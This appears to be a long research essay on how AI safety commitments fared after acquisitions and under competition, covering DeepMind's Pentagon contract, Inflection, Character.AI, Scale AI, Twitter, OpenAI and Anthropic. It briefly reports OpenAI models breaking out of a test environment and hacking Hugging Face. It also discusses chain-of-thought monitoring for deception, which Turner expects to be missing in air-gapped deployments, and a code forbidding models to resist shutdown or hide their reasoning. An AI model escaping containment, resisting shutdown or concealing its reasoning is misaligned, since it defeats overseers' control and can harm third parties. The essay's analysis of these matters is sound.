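Google has delayed models since then, though apparently for reasons other than safety. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates in 2026, which three DeepMind engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritize coding (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A late launch is therefore poor evidence that a safety review held up the release.

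### Hassabis gives up the laboratory

Hassabis left his post as DeepMind's chief executive three weeks before news of the September transfer came out, but stayed on as chair. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, describes a strategic role in which he advises the laboratory's leaders and works on "global AGI matters". Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app.

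Kavukcuoglu's title is senior vice president, not chief executive, and he reports to Sundar Pichai, so DeepMind's chain of command now looks much like that of any other part of Google. One engineer told Nolan that the change was a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also found DeepMind employees who thought the unit was losing more of its independence.

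Kavukcuoglu's location in California adds to this impression. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) described two competing explanations for why Hassabis had stepped back. Hassabis told staff that the decision was his own and that he wanted time for "the big picture". A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership.

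The handover may not change much about safety. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for 13 years, since its early days, so he learned its habits from the people who formed them. Axios reported that he had been more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis, and one engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Some of the handover of release decisions may therefore have happened before the announcement.

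DeepMind lost the leadership of a founder who had bargained with Google for years over who would control AGI and who could still threaten to resign. Google can more easily ignore a chair who advises. Hassabis may still influence Pichai, and chief scientist of Alphabet is a senior position, but he no longer runs the laboratory.

Google was also pushing DeepMind's scientists towards its main product. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites the Financial Times as finding that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year. Google confirmed that they had moved to Gemini and to areas such as enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Competition explains much of this. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and an independent DeepMind in the same position might have reorganised just as sharply.

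### How a ban became a judgement

Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to supply AI to the Pentagon. The protests came mainly from Google's own staff, but the resulting principles also gave DeepMind's researchers a written rule matching the ban on military use that DeepMind's founders had demanded in 2014.

The 2022 *Progress Update* prints the rules as they then stood. Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

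1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them.
3. Surveillance that breaks international norms.
4. Anything built for a purpose that goes against generally recognised international law or human rights.

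In February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance. Google says the core of the revised principles is to pursue AI where the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later told an interviewer that nothing had changed about the principles because this test had always been fundamental. The old text did contain the test, but applied it only to the first area it listed. The bans on weapons and surveillance were separate rules that applied regardless of the benefits.

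The new text makes it harder for a reviewer to stop a targeting system. Instead of only having to establish that the system's main purpose is to injure people, the reviewer has to persuade executives that the harm is too large compared with benefits that other executives have estimated, including a safer democracy. Hassabis made the democracy argument himself, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments because democratic values might not win.

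Google's old ban covered technologies whose principal purpose was injury, so it didn't clearly forbid selling a general-purpose service to an army. In 2021, while the ban was in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a shared cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government worth roughly $1.2 billion. Google's lawyers could have argued that Gemini was a general-purpose service too.

### The Pentagon contract

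In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's AI safety team, tried to get Google to refuse as well, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

He first posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel that drew more than 125 approving reactions, which he used to find people who might sign a petition. Within a day or two, about 250 employees of DeepMind and Google Research had signed it, asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop a deal without limits on weapons and surveillance. In March, according to Turner, Dean and 18 DeepMind employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had recruited eight of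 the 18 and put Dean in touch with the organisers.

Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because its researchers had signed the brief and because the company had dropped a military contract after protests in 2018. The 2018 dissent was still affecting Google's business eight years later.

Google signed anyway in April 2026. The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to press reports quoted by Turner, it states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Nolan reported that DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch publicly called the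 restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he was "incredibly ashamed".

Google's managers answered that selling access to commercial models under standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so DeepMind might have faced the same pressure if it had remained independent, though it would have made its own decision.

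Turner objected to the contract on technical grounds. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discusses monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task, for signs of deception. Turner expected the Pentagon to run Gemini on computers with no connection to Google, where Google's staff could not do this monitoring, and he doubted that the military had trained people to do it instead. He was guessing about the set-up, but if he was right, DeepMind could fully maintain this practice and still have an important customer it didn't cover.

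### Checking Turner's account

Turner wrote his essay to persuade, and he tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. Nolan independently confirms the outline, including Turner's resignation in June over the contract, his months of internal campaigning and his attempt to enlist Dean. They disagree about when employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reject or reconsider the deal. Turner says more than 600 had signed by the time news of the contract broke, while Nolan says more than 580 signed afterwards. The timing matters because the company rejected its employees' advice only if it had the letter before it signed the contract. If the letter came later, the company only declined to change its mind.

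Nobody seems to have stopped Turner from speaking. Dean had lunch with him. When Turner sent Hassabis an unsolicited message about his proposed rules for military contracts, Hassabis replied and told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate them. Many companies would be less receptive to a researcher who wrote to the chief executive. But Turner says the policy staff stopped replying, and that managers kept assuring him Google would never sign such a deal. He later learned from a group chat that it had signed one.

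Google had already put limits on dissent. In the April 2024 memo announcing the Responsible AI researchers' move, Pichai told employees that Google was "a business" and no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He also said that open discussion was worth preserving. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising through its large internal channels, so he approached people privately, and some potential supporters may never have heard about the petition.

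Google employs well over 150,000 people, so the 600 signatures came from fewer than one employee in 250. The share of DeepMind staff who signed was certainly higher, but the signatures don't show that most of the laboratory opposed the contract.

Very few people resigned over it. Turner knew of one other, René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security. DeepMind lost many well-known researchers in 2026, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, but the employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to large offers from competitors, shares in companies about to go public, frustration at being behind, and burnout. Counting all of these people as dissenters would greatly exaggerate how many left over safety or ethics.

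In May 2026, other employees in London began campaigning for a union. Nolan describes the campaign as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier laboratory and traces it to the removal of the weapons ban. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. With a union, the company could no longer end a discussion by failing to reply, as it could with the petitions. It is unclear whether a union could bargain over who buys the models as well as over pay and hours.

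### The drone-swarm contest

In the same months, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that take spoken orders. Its proposal was among those selected to go further, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government it was withdrawing. Turner cites a Bloomberg report, based on records its journalists saw, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

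The records don't prove that the review caused the withdrawal, but that is the most likely explanation, and Turner accepts that Google's review process sometimes works. The case also shows how much evidence outsiders can miss. If Bloomberg had not seen the records, the public would have had only Google's explanation about resources, and the withdrawal would have looked like a staffing problem instead of one of the best signs that the review works.

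Two months later Google signed the classified contract. Turner's explanation is that a reviewer can judge a project with one obvious use, such as a drone swarm, but can't weigh the harms of a contract for "any lawful" purpose because nobody will tell Google what the purposes are. Money could be a simpler explanation. A prize contest is easy to give up, but refusing the general contract might have led to Google being treated like Anthropic, which included an order for the military to stop using its products. The two explanations are compatible. Google's review process stopped a project that was clearly about weapons and inexpensive to abandon, and the contract was a harder test because it was vague and expensive to refuse.

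### A seat at the table

Hassabis defends working this way. In interviews for Mallaby's biography, he recalled that DeepMind's founders had wanted a "trustless" arrangement that would keep AI safe even if they could not trust Google. He came to think this was unrealistic, because a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis and a safety charter written years ahead would set the wrong limits. So he put his energy "into creating real trust" (quoted in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*). In his view, someone who has worked well with Google's leaders will be included when a safety question comes up and can help decide it.

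Turner replied that a person at the table faces the same crisis as a board, but with less transparency and with shares, friendships and a reputation tied to the company. He also asked what having a seat there had achieved. Hassabis had been at the table throughout the Pentagon negotiations, and the contract contained no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. Kirsch reached the same conclusion in the essay "Trust is not Governance".

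DeepMind's history gives Hassabis some support. The 2015 safety board met once, and two of its members helped to build a competitor. Google's AI Principles also looked like a formal structure, with published bans and a team of reviewers, but Google rewrote them when they became inconvenient. However, Google controlled both the board's fate and the text of the principles, so neither was ever trustless in the founders' sense. Google refused every version of oversight that it could not have overruled. These failures are therefore weak evidence of how a body with its own legal rights would have behaved.

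His point about drawing lines too early is stronger. An AI charter written in 2014 would have offered no useful guidance on chatbots, but the point is less convincing for autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders drew a line there in 2014 and again in a public pledge in 2018, and in 2026 they knew exactly which contract was about to cross it or come close. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the opposite case for emergencies, arguing that the company needs strong commitments beforehand. If an experiment suddenly produces a far more powerful model, somebody has to have the right to stop work, and there will be "big pressures not to do it". Even a crude rule can be useful when everyone present has a reason to make an exception.

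It is hard to know from outside how much influence Hassabis had over the Pentagon contract. He may have prevented worse terms, as Turner concedes, or he may have wanted the deal, given what he has said about defending democracies. If he wanted it, the contract can't show whether giving DeepMind's leader a say in Google's decisions works, because he got what he wanted. It would instead mean that the values of DeepMind's leadership had changed, and that a structure relying on trust in one leader had no way to register objections from the people below him.

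Trust of this kind is also hard to pass to a successor. Hassabis spent years earning Pichai's confidence and then gave up running the laboratory. Pichai may trust Kavukcuoglu just as much, but a successor Google appoints has less standing to refuse the company than a founder it spent years trying to keep.

Turner's alternative had the same weakness. His 25-page framework proposed a review body of seven senior staff, two of them from the cloud division that sells to governments. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days but could not forbid one, though Google would have had to tell its AI employees each year when it had overruled the body. The framework depended on the chief scientist, Dean, whom everyone would have had to trust to appoint the members. Turner offered Dean the idea over lunch, and Dean did not take it up. Even if Google had adopted the framework that spring, Dean would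 have been gone within five months, because he left in August to start a company.

Hassabis still supports some formal rules. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes his proposal for a standards body within the US government, modelled on the stockbroker regulator FINRA, that would govern every company making frontier models. This is consistent with his doubts about company boards, since a regulator would bind competitors too and wouldn't depend on Google's permission. But its staff would have to write rules in advance, and they would draw some lines in the wrong places. Senior DeepMind staff were also among about 1,337 employees of AI laboratories who asked the US government in 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Clark.

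## Other AI teams that changed owners: Inflection, Character.AI, Scale AI and Twitter

DeepMind is an unusual case because its founders bargained over safety before they sold the company and for seven years afterwards. Four other deals took different forms, so comparing them helps to show which parts of DeepMind's experience are common, though the public record of each is much thinner.

| Company | Deal | Price | Who moved | Who ran the old products afterwards |
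|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Full purchase by Elon Musk, October 2022 | $44 billion | Nobody, but about half the staff soon lost their jobs | Twitter, under Musk |
| Inflection | Licence-and-hire deal with Microsoft, March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly everyone, including two of the three founders | Inflection, under new managers |
| Character.AI | Licence-and-hire deal with Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and some of the researchers | Character.AI |
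| Scale AI | Sale of a 49% stake to Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | The chief executive and the head of its safety lab | Scale AI, under a new chief executive |

Twitter's buyer was an individual rather than a larger company, but the case shows what an owner with full control can do when nobody has promised the team autonomy.

### What Inflection had promised

Mustafa Suleyman, who had pushed for an ethics and safety board at DeepMind, founded Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company built Pi, a chatbot designed to be a friendly companion. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety promises to the White House. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) described safety as the reason for founding the company. In it, the company promised to have outside experts attack its models, publicly list the models' known limitations,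 and share findings about dangerous abilities with governments and other companies.

Three months later, Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) described a review process in which an in-house safety team tested each model before launch, and a model that failed could not be released. The team was "not beholden to a product or technical team", and it could delay a launch or scrap a feature even if colleagues disliked the decision. It also watched for misuse around the clock, and automatic alarms called in safety staff when users behaved strangely.

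Inflection's policy gave its reviewers the power to stop a release, but it doesn't name any launch they had stopped, and the company was only nineteen months old. The policy also included steps that were still only planned, which were to open Inflection's security bug bounty to the public by the end of the year and to publish a technical paper on safety later.

Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff less than five months after Inflection published this policy. The policy stayed with Inflection, as is usual in a licence-and-hire deal.

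Microsoft had made the same promises to the White House in July 2023, so both companies were supposed to allow outside testing and share information after the split. But the independent team that could bar a launch was Inflection's own idea, and the White House promises did not require Microsoft to copy it.

In May 2024, two months after the deal, Microsoft and Inflection both signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which required each of them to publish a safety framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Microsoft among the companies that had done so and Inflection among those that had not. Inflection had by then turned to selling to businesses, and may have had no new frontier model to write a framework about. But its new managers made the commitment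 themselves, after the company had lost its team.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept the 2023 promises. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Microsoft was among the six highest-scoring companies, which all scored at least 60%. Inflection scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

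Inflection's zero on that promise is weak evidence that the deal damaged its security. Ten other companies also scored zero. The scores measure what companies disclose, and Inflection had said in its 2023 policy that it could not reveal all its security measures. They also combine evidence from before and after the team left. The more useful finding is that the White House created no mechanism to check whether companies kept their promises, so when a company loses nearly all its staff, no outsider is responsible for checking which promises it can still keep.

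### When hiring a team counts as a merger

British regulators examined the deal for its effect on competition. Their reasoning is relevant to safety because they had to decide whether a business can move with a group of its employees. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains that British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control. An enterprise means the activities of a business, regardless of which legal entity carries them on.

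Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", such as any company might get by hiring people and buying equipment. Inflection's employees had each resigned and accepted individual offers, and the deal didn't depend on a minimum number accepting. Microsoft said it had bought the licence so that the employees could use their knowledge without the risk of a lawsuit, and Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology.

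The CMA decided that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring similar people one at a time, because the team arrived with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" and could immediately continue its earlier work on consumer chatbots. It added that acquiring a team with relevant know-how could count as a merger even without any other assets.

A team's habits can therefore survive this kind of deal, at least according to an authority that read both companies' internal documents. But the authority was referring to product development habits, such as tuning a chatbot to respond to people's emotions. The published decision redacts the list of roles that moved, so it doesn't show whether the safety reviewers went to Microsoft, stayed or left for other jobs.

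Under the decision, part of Inflection's business moved to Microsoft for the purposes of competition law, but the safety promises attached to that business stayed with Inflection. A government could close this gap by requiring a company that hires most of a laboratory's staff to state which of the laboratory's commitments it will adopt. The company could still refuse to adopt any, but its refusal would be public.

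Pi's users stayed with Inflection too. Microsoft agreed to lend back some former employees for technical support during a transition period. In August 2024 Inflection announced limits on free use of Pi to reduce the strain on its computers while it built its business products. New managers and a largely new staff had to keep up the round-the-clock monitoring the old team had promised, for a product that was no longer the company's main concern.

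### Suleyman's team at Microsoft

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist, so the absorbed team's leaders got senior jobs, as McDonnell Douglas's leaders had at Boeing. At first they had little chance to show how careful they would be with a frontier model. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. The team worked on Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

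The companies renegotiated that contract in 2025. In November, Suleyman announced a new team to build "humanist superintelligence", his term for very advanced AI that stays under human control. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Simonyan and other core researchers would shift their attention to this effort. The next month, Suleyman pledged in an interview that development would stop if AI systems began to threaten humanity, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*.

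In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and asked for public comment. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and is supposed to guide development from 2027. The code forbids the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

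As a Microsoft executive, Suleyman still talks about catastrophic risks, and his stated values have changed little since 2023. In its July 2023 announcement, Inflection said that powerful systems must "always remain under meaningful human control", and the new code has the same aim. At the end of November 2026 he said that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026).

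His statements are weaker evidence about how the team works. Nobody has defined what would trigger a pledge to stop when AI threatens humanity, and DeepMind's agreement about AGI has the same weakness. Talking about safety can also help to sell a product. Two days after the draft code came out, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Suleyman's view that a competitor's way of training its model could make AI impossible to control. He may well believe this, but saying it could also help Microsoft sell its own products.

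The 2026 code and Inflection's 2023 policy also restrict different parties. The code's reported rules require the model to obey people and let them switch it off, while Inflection's policy barred managers from launching a model that had failed its review. An obedient model is safe only if the people giving the orders are careful, so a code for models can't replace a review process. Microsoft's published safety framework may fill part of that gap, but a Microsoft model that reviewers had held back would be better evidence of a working review process.

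Suleyman also told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that laboratories should tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. But he listed several obstacles to letting independent evaluators work inside companies, including finding a neutral party and agreeing on when to start. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other laboratories were discussing.

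Microsoft reorganised Copilot in 2026 and promoted a former Snap executive there, while Suleyman shifted his focus to models. The leaders Microsoft had hired for their skill with consumer chatbots may therefore have less say over the chatbot most of its customers use. If so, they could remain cautious in their lab work without that caution protecting those customers.

In April 2025, Microsoft dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer, after she interrupted a speech by Suleyman at the company's fiftieth anniversary event to protest against its sales of AI to the Israeli military. Many employers would dismiss someone for disrupting a public event, so we can infer little from this about how Microsoft would treat a researcher who told a manager privately that a model was unsafe.

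### Who answered for Character.AI

Character.AI had been less cautious than Google, which hired its founders. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had developed a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, partly because of safety concerns. They left and founded Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters. In August 2024 Google rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal (LexisNexis). Character.AI kept the app and most of its staff.

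Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Character.AI user in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google that October, two months after the founders had returned to Google. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on one of the app's chatbots.

A second parent, a mother from Texas, also said in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that she was suing Character.AI, its founders and Google for endangering her son's health. She alleged that Google knowingly helped develop the product, and pointed out that the company now held licensing rights.

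The judge in Garcia's case rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing it (*Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) and let her pursue claims against Google. On 7 January 2026 a court filing announced a settlement that covered Character.AI, both founders and Google (Duffy). The defendants also settled several other families' cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

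All of them therefore had to answer for the alleged harm in some way. Inflection's employees were no longer bound by its voluntary promises once they changed jobs, but changing jobs did not free Character.AI's founders from Garcia's lawsuit, because she had sued them personally. Their new employer also had to defend itself. A company considering such a deal now has a financial reason to find out how safe the start-up's product is, even if it isn't buying the product.

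The strength of that reason is uncertain. The defendants did not admit liability or disclose the terms, so outsiders don't know how much of the settlement Google paid. No court ruled at trial on whether a company that licenses technology and hires its inventors is responsible for what the old product did. Google was also more exposed to liability than a typical parent, since the founders had begun their work there and the families accused Google of helping to develop the app before the deal. A parent that had not dealt with the start-up before hiring its staff would have a better defence.

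Character.AI became stricter after its founders left. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a drastic step for an app popular with teenagers. By then it faced several lawsuits and questions from Congress, which probably explain the change better than the founders' departure does. As with the nuclear plants, the owner took more care once harm had become expensive. A licence-and-hire deal need not make the old company less careful, provided that it can still be held financially liable for harm.

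Google made Shazeer one of the technical leaders of Gemini. An absorbed team can also spread its habits to its parent, and Google had once thought the founders' product too risky to release. The lawsuits concern Character.AI's app, so they can't show whether the founders changed how Google reviews its own chatbots.

### Scale AI's safety lab

Scale AI sold training data to most of the leading laboratories and also tested their models. In November 2023 it opened a Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) and hired Summer Yue from Google DeepMind to lead it. SEAL later became the first independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute. The arrangement let developers have their models tested before release without the government building its own testing facilities (Scale AI).

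An evaluator needs good tests and a reputation for neutrality. In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. The shares carried no voting rights, and Scale remained a separate company. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Jason Droege replaced him (Contrary Research).

Meta had acquired no formal authority over Scale, but Meta's competitors were still worried. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before pulling back, and that OpenAI began winding down its work with Scale soon after the deal. Sacra put Scale's yearly revenue at about $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, so Google's planned spending equalled roughly 13% of it. These customers had been giving Scale unreleased model outputs, safety data and the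 criteria they used to grade their models, so they had reason to worry about who might see this material, even if Scale's employees behaved exactly as before.

Most of that business was training data, so the figures don't show how many evaluations SEAL lost. But they do suggest that an independent tester can lose access to the models it tests when one developer buys a large stake in the tester. None of the six signs for judging an absorbed team would reveal this loss, because they concern what happens inside the team, not among its customers.

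SEAL continued after the deal, and in March 2026 Scale launched Scale Labs, a larger research division built on it, according to *Scale AI*, an online encyclopedia article. SEAL's leader, Yue, left. She announced in July 2025 that she was joining Wang's laboratory at Meta to work on safety and alignment, according to IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, a weak source that also says she had been Wang's chief of staff for AI at Scale. At Inflection, by contrast, the staff left together and the policy stayed.

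If that is right, she has worked closely with the head of the laboratory and can probably get a meeting with him the same day, which is more than the process-safety staff at BP's refineries could count on. But she may also find it harder to oppose him, since she owes him both jobs. Her title shows that Meta wanted someone to do this work, but not whether she can delay a model. Meta's published safety framework doesn't settle the question either, because the company released it in February 2025, four months before the Scale deal.

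### Twitter's ethics team

Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, published results that embarrassed the company. In 2021 its researchers reported that Twitter's program for cropping photographs tended to favour white people over black people and women over men. Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically, then offered prizes to outsiders who could find other biases in the program. Later that year the researchers reported that Twitter's ranking of posts boosted right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries they studied.

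Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Eight days later the company dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, including nearly everyone on the ethics team. The first-year turnover rates measured after other acquisitions don't apply to a case like this, because nobody had time to resign, object or train a successor.

Musk said that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, which could explain large cuts, but about half of the team would have kept their jobs if the cuts had fallen evenly. Nearly all of them lost their jobs, which suggests that the new owner considered their work dispensable. No customer, contract or regulator required Twitter to study its own biases.

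Twitter's privacy obligations fared better because they were legally binding. Five months before the sale, Twitter had paid the FTC $150 million to settle a privacy case and accepted an order that required it to protect users' data, whoever owned the company. Twitter's heads of privacy, security and compliance still resigned within two weeks of the sale. But when Musk wanted to give outside journalists full access to Twitter's internal systems, the remaining security employees limited what the journalists could see. The FTC later credited those employees with preventing a breach of the order. Unlike the ethics team, they could refuse part of the owner's instruction on the grounds that obeying it might be illegal.

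### Buying a safety group for its own sake

Sometimes the buyer wants the safety work itself. In September 2025 F5, which sells equipment to manage and protect traffic to corporate websites and applications, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses and blocks dangerous inputs and outputs. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, whose tools let developers attack their own AI applications to find security flaws, and build them into its platform for corporate AI agents.

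Such deals can give a small group far more reach, because a tool that developers had to find and install themselves can become part of a system they already use. Both buyers also have a commercial reason to keep the work going, since companies will pay for protection against an agent that leaks their data. The new owners of nuclear plants similarly had a reason to pay for maintenance.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo also raises the problem that Scale's customers had with Meta. Developers have used Promptfoo to test models from many companies, and one of those companies will now own it. Because Promptfoo's main tool is open source, outsiders can inspect the code and run their own copy, which should make bias easier to detect than in a private evaluation service. But even if thousands of companies use its tools, the acquired security team might not gain the right to hold back an OpenAI model.

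## A comparison with labs that were not bought: OpenAI and Anthropic

Google moved its responsibility teams between departments, dropped its ban on weapons work and signed a Pentagon contract that hundreds of its researchers opposed. Competition might have pushed an independent DeepMind to do much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rough test of this, because they built rival models in the same years under their own managers.

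### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It gave the team four years to reach its goal and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, as Shapira noted in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got close to that share. The team drew on OpenAI's regular computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

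Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. One possible reading was 5% a year for four years, measured against the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then doubled every year (an invented rate), the team's share of each year's total would have been:

5% → 2.5% → 1.25% → 0.6%

OpenAI could have kept that version of the promise while the team's share shrank. A buyer's promise of resources to an acquired lab has the same weakness unless it promises a share of each year's total.

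In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

That May, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from criticising the company, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then dropped the terms. Nothing in the record of DeepMind under Google is as harsh, and Alex Turner published a long attack on Google's Pentagon contract after he resigned.

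OpenAI kept closing teams. It dissolved a group that studied readiness for AGI, and in early 2026 it moved the seven members of its mission alignment team to other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. In a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), it said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

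Spreading the work out may be an improvement because it puts risk analysts next to the engineers. Google gave the same reason for one of its moves in 2024. But even excluding the disputed case, OpenAI closed three such teams in under two years, while Google moved its responsibility teams four times between 2022 and September 2026. The count is crude because the teams differed greatly in size. Still, it is hard to blame Google's reorganisations on the purchase of DeepMind when OpenAI, which nobody bought, reorganised at least as often.

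### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The best evidence that competition weakens safety commitments is in the text of those commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI originally said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that, after a revision in April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

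Anthropic had a similar exception by then. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was the first framework of this kind, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the policy's versions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

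In February 2026 Anthropic completely dropped the implied promise to pause. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the whole industry.

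Companies have an obvious reason to blame competitors for a decision they wanted to make anyway. But Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. If the heads of labs with and without a parent company give the same reason, it probably doesn't come from ownership.

Companies also tend to loosen their rules when following them is about to become a burden. In May 2025, Anthropic brought in a stricter set of safeguards for the first time, and in the same month it narrowed their security requirements to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, a change that Anthropic (2026) calls minor. Google kept its weapons ban for almost seven years, then removed it as military demand for AI grew.

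Williams and Freund first disliked the 2026 revision but came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place and agreed to publish regular Risk Reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. They also explain that the old promise could backfire, because staff have a reason not to admit that a model is dangerous if admitting it triggers an expensive pause. A parent company that punishes a lab for every delay would create the same incentive.

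### Stopping work in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its model Astra for safety reasons, although its closures suggest it no longer listened to its safety staff. Other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then found that Astra might be able to attack well-defended computer systems with little human help. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

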